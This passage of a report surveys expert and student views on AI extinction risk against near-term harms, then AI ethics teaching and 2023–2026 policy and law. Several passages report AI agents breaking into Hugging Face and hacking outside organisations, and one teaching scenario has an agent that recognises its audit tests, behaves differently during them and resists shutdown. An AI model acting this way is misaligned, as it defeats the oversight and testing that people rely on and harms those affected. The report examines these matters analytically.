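| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because some people gave very high estimates. If five researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 52%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16%. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of participants put the probability at 10% or more.

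The middle row is a reason to be careful with all these numbers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by AI from any cause. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave higher estimates, and the 3.2-point gap between the means is larger than chance would normally produce. Members of the public made a similar mistake when YouGov asked them about nuclear war and extinction.

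Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

Critics also had doubts about the survey's organisers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers thought the results were skewed towards alarm. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from groups that promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which fear of AI catastrophe is common. Only 15% of the people invited took part, and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. If such people were also more likely to respond, the averages are too high.

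About 68% of the survey's participants thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

The survey supports the claim that many AI researchers took extinction seriously in 2023. It gives much less support to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, since the median estimate was only 5% for a whole century. Opinions may have changed since the survey, which took place nearly three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

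### Where the 3% figure comes from

In April 2026 the *Nature* article "AI doom warnings are getting louder" reported that only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about existential risk, which seems to contradict all this. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London. The team released the paper in March 2026 but carried out the survey in June and July 2024, so the results can't show how researchers reacted to anything that happened in 2026.

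The team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these people, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers then sorted the answers by hand into about fifty categories, with up to three categories for each answer. These are some of the results:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
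| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |

The 3.4% represents about 126 people. Some of the other 96.6% may also have been concerned about extinction, just as some of the 95.5% outside the bias category may have been concerned about discrimination. With so many categories, even the most common worry appeared in only about a tenth of the answers.

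The 3% figure also depends on how the team defined its categories. Someone who wrote about losing control of AI might have had extinction in mind, but would be counted under "alignment and control". Adding that category and three smaller ones (advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment) would bring the total to at most 12%. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about alignment or control.

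But grouping the answers in the same way supports the other side even more. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Like the public in Quinnipiac's poll, these researchers worried more about what people would do with AI than about what it might do by itself.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their survey isn't enough to support this, because it shows what worries people most, not which danger is largest or where government money would do most good. The low response rate, 7.6%, is another reason for caution, and the researchers acknowledge that people who choose to answer such a survey may not be typical.

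### How a 5% risk can come second

The 5% and the 3% come from different questions. Grace and colleagues asked how probable extinction was, while the London team asked people to name their greatest worry. A researcher could think AI has a 5% chance of eventually causing extinction but name misinformation as their greatest worry, because they are nearly certain that AI is already spreading it and their own work might help to reduce it.

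Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 survey participants how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme". The share was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. It was 71% for worsening inequality.

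However, people may not think society should spend the most on what worries them most. Someone who accepted a 5% estimate and judged risks by expected loss, as in Gowers's calculation, would probably put the most money into preventing extinction. In the 2023 survey, 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. That doesn't show whether they would put extinction first either, because the survey's definition of safety research was broad and one version of the question listed work on bias as an example.

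### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their estimates. Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and thought that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

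The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of all participants had never heard of it or knew only the name. The most concerned experts, however, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

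Field suggests that advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. This might help, but the survey can't show that learning about safety makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about it. The survey also included very few safety researchers, and their average scores on all nine statements are consistent with a group of just seven. Most of them came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that Field belonged to. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part.

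The clusters overlapped. About 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These participants might think Yudkowsky is wrong that doom is nearly certain and still want someone to study how to keep AI under control.

### A panel of 272 experts

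The experts in the most recent of these surveys divide even less neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, people answer the same questions several times and learn from each other anonymously. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks in their own areas and gave reasons. In October, and again in November, they saw the group's ratings and reasons and could change their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the rest, and repetition helps clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding a question.

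All the experts could also choose three of 24 risks as the ones that most concerned them over the next five years. The most common choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8%
- concentration of power, 23.5%
- disinformation and influence, 22.1%
- loss of a shared sense of reality, 21.6%
- dangerous AI capabilities, 21.6%

The 26.8% who chose weapons and cyberattacks were each picking three risks, so they did not necessarily consider this one the greatest danger. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

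Several of these risks include both near-term harms and threats to humanity. An AI-assisted cyberattack could shut down one hospital, and an AI-designed virus could kill billions. Gebru and colleagues complain that AI concentrates power in a few hands, and critics of Anthropic, which talks about extinction, fear the same thing from that company. Saeri and colleagues classified risks mainly by their source rather than by how many people might die, so extinction was not one of the 24 options.

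The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming companies and governments took no extra precautions, their average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for concentration of power. These figures are much higher than most p(doom) estimates for such a short period, but they cover much milder outcomes. A million deaths counted as a catastrophe, and so did a financial loss of more than $100 billion, even if nobody died.

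With practical, affordable precautions, five risks still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Three were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power. The other two were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, which critics of extinction warnings often say get too little attention.

The panel may have been more worried than experts in general. Its members specialised in AI risk, many had volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the results.

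## What students of AI ethics are taught

Many people who might teach students about extinction risk know little about the arguments for it. Field surveyed 111 experts, two-thirds of them academics. Only 47% of the experts said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, and the academics had rarely heard its more specialised terms.

The ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ayanna Howard argued in 2021 that universities should include ethics more fully and systematically in AI education, because future developers need to think about how their work could affect people's lives. Their reasoning applies as much to software that rejects Black job applicants as to AI agents that escape a test, but teachers still have to decide how to divide a term between them.

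Warnings that AI threatens humanity and lessons on near-term harms compete mainly for teaching time. One ethics teacher told the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that they mostly teach a single block of four or eight hours in each programme. After a brief introduction to ethics, they spend most of it on current uses of AI such as credit scoring and facial recognition.

### What the syllabi cover

Near-term harms had most of the room before ChatGPT, and they still do. The early evidence comes from two overlapping studies. Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020), in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, analysed 115 syllabi for technology ethics courses in general, which instructors had shared online. The same three researchers then looked at 31 courses specifically on AI ethics, from 22 American universities. Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020), in *More Than “If Time Allows”*, give the share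 of those courses that covered each topic:

| Topic | Share of courses |
|---|---|
| Bias | 87% |
| Automation and robots | 71% |
| Law and policy | 55% |
| Philosophy and morality | 45% |
| Consequences of algorithms, such as filter bubbles | 45% |
| Privacy | 32% |
| Future of AI | 26% |
| History of AI | 19% |

Eight courses (26%) covered "Future of AI", which included superintelligence and the public quarrel between Elon Musk, who wanted early regulation, and Mark Zuckerberg, who thought Musk's fears were harmful. Some of the eight may have discussed only future jobs, and some courses covered AI as an existential threat under philosophy instead, so the figure doesn't show how many courses discussed extinction. Garrett and colleagues warn that their categories overlap too much for the percentages to be a strong signal of importance.

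The best recent evidence is from Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, who collected 24 university syllabi from 2023 to 2025. Hooper sorted the topics into four groups, counting each topic once per syllabus:

| Group | Examples | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Here and now | Algorithmic bias, predictive policing | 127 | 45% |
| Practical guidance | Fairness, accountability | 93 | 33% |
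| Timeless foundations | Ethical theories, definitions of AI | 56 | 20% |
| Beyond the horizon | The singularity, AI as capable as people | 9 | 3% |

The 3% is a share of topics, not of courses. At most 38% of the courses listed one of the nine futuristic topics, and the share is lower if any syllabus listed more than one. A typical course in this sample therefore listed little or nothing about the distant future. But a syllabus is only a plan, and a class on "governance" could easily turn to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI.

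Environmental harm also accounted for only nine topics, eight of them in the "here and now" group, although data centres were using far more power by then. So bias and fairness leave little room for the environment as well as for extinction. Hooper responds with a checklist for teachers that includes "the singularity and existential risk" as one item and has a separate six-item section on the environment.

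Courses can also concentrate on some near-term harms and neglect others. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 American syllabi, three-quarters of them for graduate courses. The most popular themes were ethics, fairness and social impact. The least popular were colonialism's effects and justice, meaning what people need to overcome the particular barriers they face.

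That study can't show how much attention courses give to extinction, because the researchers weren't looking for it. They also found some of the syllabi by searching for phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus", so it's unsurprising that fairness was a popular topic. They used a language model for much of the analysis, and its output at one point included made-up syllabi, so they checked its counts by hand.

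### Whether the warnings changed courses

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction has taken over AI ethics teaching, but they don't show whether the warnings of 2023 made a smaller difference. Garrett's 26% and Hooper's 3% aren't comparable, because one is a share of courses and the other a share of topics, and the samples come from different universities. Hooper also doesn't break the topics down by year. Nine of the 24 syllabi date from 2023, and teachers wrote some of those before the Center for AI Safety published its statement that May.

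An earlier study by Hooper and a colleague compared AI ethics syllabi from before and after ChatGPT's release and noted changes in their topics. But ChatGPT gave teachers reasons besides warnings of extinction to rewrite a course, such as students' essays and copyright. A better test would follow the same courses from 2022 onwards, count the class hours spent on each danger, and ask teachers why they made any changes. It would also need to record what they dropped, because a new hour on extinction might replace an hour on bias, an hour on Kant or a guest lecture.

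Researchers are still gathering basic evidence on how universities teach AI ethics. *Teaching postsecondary students about the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2025) is only the plan for a review of that teaching. It is too early to expect syllabus studies that cover the warnings of 2026.

### Whose knowledge the courses leave out

Counting topics also doesn't show how a course treats them. In *You Can't Sit With Us*, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) reviewed research on computer science education along with college syllabi in AI ethics, and accused the field of "exclusionary pedagogy". They meant that courses reduce ethics to what suits a computational approach, without engaging seriously with other kinds of knowledge or admitting the limits of their own. They wanted computer scientists to teach the subject in real collaboration with other fields.

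A course could spend ten weeks on bias and still deserve this criticism. Students might learn to equalise two error rates without asking why the police are using the software, whether they should have bought it at all, or what the people it misidentifies think should happen. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) makes the related argument that AI ethics teaching engages too little with historical injustice and power. It adds that universities' support for such teaching often depends on politics, as recent events in the United States have shown. Ethics courses could therefore lose support for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction.

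The criticism applies to AI safety teaching too. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers often treat alignment as a formal property they can verify, and use benchmarks as substitutes for moral standards. A student could learn to measure whether a model follows its developer's intentions without asking whether those intentions are good.

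### How much room the rules provide

Many students of AI don't have to take an ethics course. For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 569 American universities, which produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. Just over a third of the 66 AI majors they could analyse required a course on AI ethics, as did just under a quarter of the 87 minors. Students who don't have to take such a course may still encounter ethics in a technical one, but this used to be rare. Garrett and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 200 courses at leading computer science departments, which found that only 12% of the technical courses mentioned ethics.

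The main curriculum guidelines for computer science don't settle which dangers to teach. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) issues them about once a decade, most recently with the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The 2023 version recommends spending 12 of a degree's 270 core hours on AI, to cover five subjects:

- fundamental issues
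- search
- knowledge representation and reasoning
- machine learning
- applications and societal impact

An even split would give applications and societal impact 2.4 hours, or roughly two lectures, to cover false arrests, faked images, job losses and the threat to humanity. A department could find more time in the guidelines' separate area on society, ethics and the profession. None of the AI units has "safety" or "catastrophe" in its title, although a teacher could cover either under societal impact. Departments don't have to follow the guidelines, and Muzny and colleagues found no record of a university applying them as a whole.

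Two international frameworks are aimed at schools, so they mostly affect what students know before university. UNESCO's 2024 framework for students begins with human agency and accountability, and also covers safe and responsible use. The framework from the OECD and the European Commission covers AI literacy in primary and secondary education. Human agency is a useful starting point for discussing either near-term harms or threats to humanity, since a pupil can ask who is in charge when a chatbot does homework or when software runs a power grid.

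### AI safety groups and courses

Teaching about extinction risk has developed largely outside AI ethics courses, in student groups with their own reading lists and in separate courses on AI safety. One reason is that AI safety researchers have often defined their field by the biggest dangers. If safety means preventing catastrophe and ethics means preventing discrimination, universities will naturally teach them separately. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) traces this definition of safety to the origin of the phrase "AI safety" and argues against it.

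Money is another reason. In July 2023 *The Washington Post* reported on the spread of AI safety groups at Stanford and other elite universities. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, provided much of the money and was paying some student organisers. Critics in the article thought the movement was fixated on one kind of catastrophe and neglected others.

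This is a fair worry about students' time and careers. A donor who pays for a club can give extinction more prominence on campus than teachers would have given it. But a club doesn't take hours from the ethics syllabus, and it may attract students who would never have taken an ethics course. Funding from people who fear extinction also doesn't show whether the readings are accurate, just as a Ford Foundation grant doesn't discredit research on bias.

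Students who are taught AI safety and AI ethics separately may hear only one side of the dispute. A safety group that never reads Timnit Gebru would leave students poorly prepared to join it, as would an ethics class that never reads Yoshua Bengio. However, the topics are starting to move into ordinary teaching. Harvard, for example, offered a computer science course on AI safety in autumn 2025.

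### What students think

Harvard also has the best-known survey of student opinion. The undergraduate association sent it to all undergraduates in April 2024 and received 273 valid responses. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

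The Harvard students weren't unusually frightened compared with American voters, 70% of whom agreed with the same wording in a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite. The students' lower figure doesn't prove that they were calmer than other people, because the surveys took place at different times and reached very different groups. The students could also choose "neutral", which probably drew some of them away from agreement.

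When the survey asked for their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words, extinction came well down the list:

| Concern | Answers |
|---|---|
| Job loss | 44 |
| Overreliance | 17 |
| Misinformation | 16 |
| Misuse | 13 |
| Inequality | 11 |
| Extinction | 9 |
| Bias | 3 |

Another 21 answers were miscellaneous. About 7% of all answers were about extinction and about 2% were about bias. Bias was the least common worry in this table, though it is the most common subject in AI ethics courses. This suggests that teachers can't count on students to arrive already worried about it. Courses still have reason to teach it, since one of their purposes is to tell students about harms that they haven't noticed or that mostly happen to other people.

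About 55% of the students surveyed wanted more classes on the future impact of generative AI. That phrase also covers effects on the job market, and about 45% of students feared for their career plans, so the result is weak evidence of demand for teaching about extinction. The report recommends courses on AI's future effects, with existential risk as one possible topic among several. Two of the survey's four authors belonged to Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, and computer science students were overrepresented in the sample.

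Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the extinction statement. The class may have persuaded them, or people who already took AI seriously may have been more likely to enrol. Hirabayashi and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't tell which.

A larger survey produced a much more alarming number. Ovi, Fierro and Smith (2025), in *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education*, surveyed 862 students at the Colorado School of Mines, an engineering university, in September 2024. The 664 who gave a p(doom) averaged 46.7%. Their answers clustered around two peaks, at about 21% and 61%, so few students may have held a view close to the average.

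The survey defined p(doom) as the probability of "catastrophic outcomes" from AI, which a student could take to include mass unemployment or a collapse of trust in the news. The 5% median from AI researchers was for a far narrower set of outcomes, extinction or something similarly permanent. Ovi and colleagues describe their sample as representative with 98% confidence, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and theirs consisted of the roughly one student in nine who chose to answer.

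The same students could choose up to three top concerns about generative AI. Misinformation came first, at 73%, followed by dishonest use at 54% and biased training data at 34%. A much larger share chose bias here than raised it at Harvard, probably because these students saw it on a list and the Harvard students had to think of it themselves. Ovi and colleagues suggest starting lessons with these three concerns, since many students can draw on their own experience of them.

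### One class, three ways

In winter 2026, the reading for the University of Washington's *Computer Ethics* included an optional paper on telephone operators, whose jobs survived for about a hundred years after the invention of digit dialling. This history can inform discussion of both near-term harms and threats to humanity without mentioning either. It is about workers losing their jobs to machines, but it is also a useful challenge to the assumption that society will hand over control as soon as a capable machine exists.

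For a direct comparison, suppose a class has 75 minutes to discuss an employer that wants an AI agent to screen job applicants.

To illustrate near-term harms, the teacher hands out invented results in which the agent passed 100 of 200 white applicants (50%) and 30 of 100 Black applicants (30%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.6, and a long-standing American rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Students then discuss Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, who should be responsible for the result, and whether the employer should use such software at all.

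**Extinction.** The teacher asks students to imagine a far more capable agent that runs the whole company and whose only goal is to raise the company's profits. It can't do that while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it that aim. Students assign their own probabilities to Bengio's four statements and calculate a total. They finish with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such numbers are guesses.

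One exercise covers both present harms and the risks from more powerful AI. An agent that screens job applicants passes an audit with a ratio of 0.95 between the pass rates of different racial groups, but the ratio among real applicants is 0.6. Students discover that the agent recognised the test applications and treated them differently. They work out who was harmed, then ask what would happen if a much more powerful system could recognise its safety tests. Finally, they consider which safeguards would help with each problem. Unannounced tests by outsiders would help with both. Comparing pass rates by race would do little to stop an agent from resisting shutdown, and an off switch wouldn't help applicants who had already been rejected.

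The joint version has the advantage of tying each harm to a particular technical failure. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) is an early analysis of university courses that looks for this kind of link, though it doesn't assume every course should cover everything equally. The joint class also starts with a problem students can easily picture, as Ovi and colleagues recommend.

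A combined class has to fit two discussions into 75 minutes. The history of discrimination in hiring would probably be cut first, and the rejected applicants could become an introduction to the supposedly bigger problem, which is close to what Raji and colleagues complained about. The objections to p(doom) might be cut too, leaving students with a frightening scenario and no time to argue with it. A teacher with three sessions could avoid most of this by giving each danger its own class before joining them in the third. A teacher with a four-hour block would need nearly all of it to do the same.

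## How the two framings have shaped policy

Extinction risk was most prominent on governments' agendas in late 2023. It became less prominent over the next two years, then somewhat more so in autumn 2026. Lawmakers passed rules on near-term harms throughout this period, and the few laws specifically about the most powerful AI models mostly address disasters far smaller than extinction.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

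Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also covered bias and privacy, but the hosts devoted most of the discussion of risk to subjects such as losing control of AI. More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other organisations complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the people AI affected most.

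Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, tried to broaden the meaning of "existential" in a speech in London that week. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" The question was a good way to draw attention to near-term harms, but it blurred two dangers that often need different remedies. President Biden had just signed an executive order that handled them separately. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government and directed agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing.

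In *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and told ministers not to let them distract from immediate problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse images. It thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. The three-year forecast has held so far, with the period nearly over, but most people who fear extinction would have agreed with it.

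The hosts of the next two big summits moved the focus further from catastrophic risk. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave much of the programme to jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest. US vice-president JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi a year later, had seven working groups, one on "safe and trusted AI" and the others on subjects such as economic growth and access to computing power.

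The two countries that founded AI safety institutes in 2023 later renamed them. Britain's became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Ministers dropped much of the language of extinction, but this did little for people who put near-term harms such as discrimination first. The British government said its institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and both institutes kept working on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

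### From "hoax" to task force

Coxon's posts and the summer's incidents put the threat to humanity back on the agenda. President Trump first responded by denying the threat. On 14 September 2026 he wrote, "I am the Hoax Buster", and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two days later, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned about AI (CNA, *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*, 2026).

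Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest in the other direction. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a bill with three main parts:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence
- a pause on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules
- federal approval before developers can deploy advanced systems

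Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An inspector would have trouble applying this definition, because nobody can test a system's abilities until it is trained. The pause is easier to enforce because it depends less on predicting what a new model can do.

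Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won back control of Congress in November (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), so their AI bills now have a better chance of reaching a vote. But many Democrats may prefer something milder than Sanders's bill, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

The White House chose voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that, according to its text, it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

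Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would head it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it was to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. But *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), in The News International, notes that Trump did not specify its powers, and he described its purpose mainly as keeping America in the lead.

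In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". His tone had changed since September, but American AI companies had no new legal duties as a result.

### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

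Other governments were more willing to talk about common rules. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States and China did not sign. President Macron said in a message, reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), that the signers included 18 heads of state and government by 23 November. He wanted countries to make acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition for selling AI in their markets, which would give companies a strong reason to sign and possibly to comply.

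Macron was speaking to a special UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. There Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop it within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the job of persuading them will pass to someone else.

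He treated the two concerns as one agenda. He argued that governments should act because leading developers were themselves warning of the dangers. He also talked about inequality. A brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, cited by allAfrica, found that models work worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council the next day that frontier systems need common baselines, and he named AI-assisted targeting in today's wars and the spread of falsehoods among the main threats to peace.

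Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a more practical proposal. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its own access to a company's models in an emergency. A small country could write both into a purchase contract without waiting for a treaty. However, the switch would stop only the models Barbados had bought, and an agent that attacks a bank could come from anywhere.

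### What the laws require

American states have written most of the country's binding rules. These are some of the main laws on catastrophic risk, followed by examples of laws on near-term harms:

| Law | In effect from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
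| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Tell users that a chatbot companion is AI, have a protocol for suicidal users, remind children to take breaks |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | May 2025 | Don't publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent; platforms must remove them within 48 hours (from May 2026) |
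| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Get a yearly independent bias audit of hiring software, notify applicants |
| Illinois HB 3773 | January 2026 | Don't use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, notify them of its use |

The California and New York frontier laws put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

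- the model helps somebody make or release a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

People who fear extinction worry most about the third scenario. But the threshold of 50 victims is far below extinction, so a law like this can cover extinction without anyone having to prove that it is possible.

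SB 53 is meant to give early warning, but its narrow definition of a reportable incident is a serious weakness. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and began in a test environment, so OpenAI could have argued that SB 53 didn't require it to report the incident.

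The laws also differ in who sets the standard. Under SB 53 a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state attorney general can fine it up to $1 million for failing to follow that framework. Under SB 243 the legislature set some of the requirements itself, such as reminding children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. An injured user can also sue the chatbot's operator for at least $1,000 per violation, but SB 53 gives the public no such right.

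Hiring law shows that a legal duty can achieve little if nobody checks compliance. New York City requires an independent audit of some hiring software to compare pass rates by race and sex, but it sets no minimum score. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring decisions enough for the law to apply. The frontier laws could have similar trouble, though a handful of very large developers is easier to track than thousands of employers.

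### Both kinds of duty in one European law

The EU's AI Act, which legislators approved in 2024, has separate timetables for the two concerns. Since February 2025 it has banned a few practices, such as using software that reads workers' emotions to monitor them. Since August 2025 it has also imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that is presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply and lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess.

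Another part of the Act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring, lending and policing. Providers of these systems will have to check their data for bias and make sure people can oversee the results. These duties were supposed to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed most of them to December 2027 after companies complained about cost and work on the technical standards ran late. The same amendments ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026.

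Europe has kept its duties for frontier AI developers on schedule, added a protection against deepfakes, and delayed protections for job applicants by 16 months. Its fines are much larger than California's. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $300 million, or 3% of that revenue, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

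Enforcement of the EU AI Act has barely begun. The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews story summarised on the page for Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents.

### How many laws address each concern

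By a rough count, American states have passed far more laws on near-term harms than on catastrophic risk. By mid-2025, 47 states had passed laws on deepfakes, according to the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia. By December 2026, at least three had passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted around 100 AI measures in 38 states by summer 2025. The governors of California and New York signed their states' frontier laws later that year, so those two laws would have made up at most about 2% of the total by year's end.

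Some of the other 98% set up committees or dealt with the government's own use of AI, so not all of them protected people from near-term harms. Counting laws also gives a minor change in a state's election law the same weight as SB 53, which applies to every large developer that does business in California. SB 53 may affect more people than dozens of narrower laws, because companies usually train one model and sell it everywhere.

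The three state frontier laws mainly require companies to disclose information, report incidents and, in Illinois, undergo audits. None of them sets a maximum acceptable risk or requires a licence before training. People who, like Russell, want proof of safety before release have won very little so far. Laws on near-term harms include more direct prohibitions, such as bans on publishing intimate deepfakes and on discriminatory hiring.

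### The lawsuit that quotes the executives

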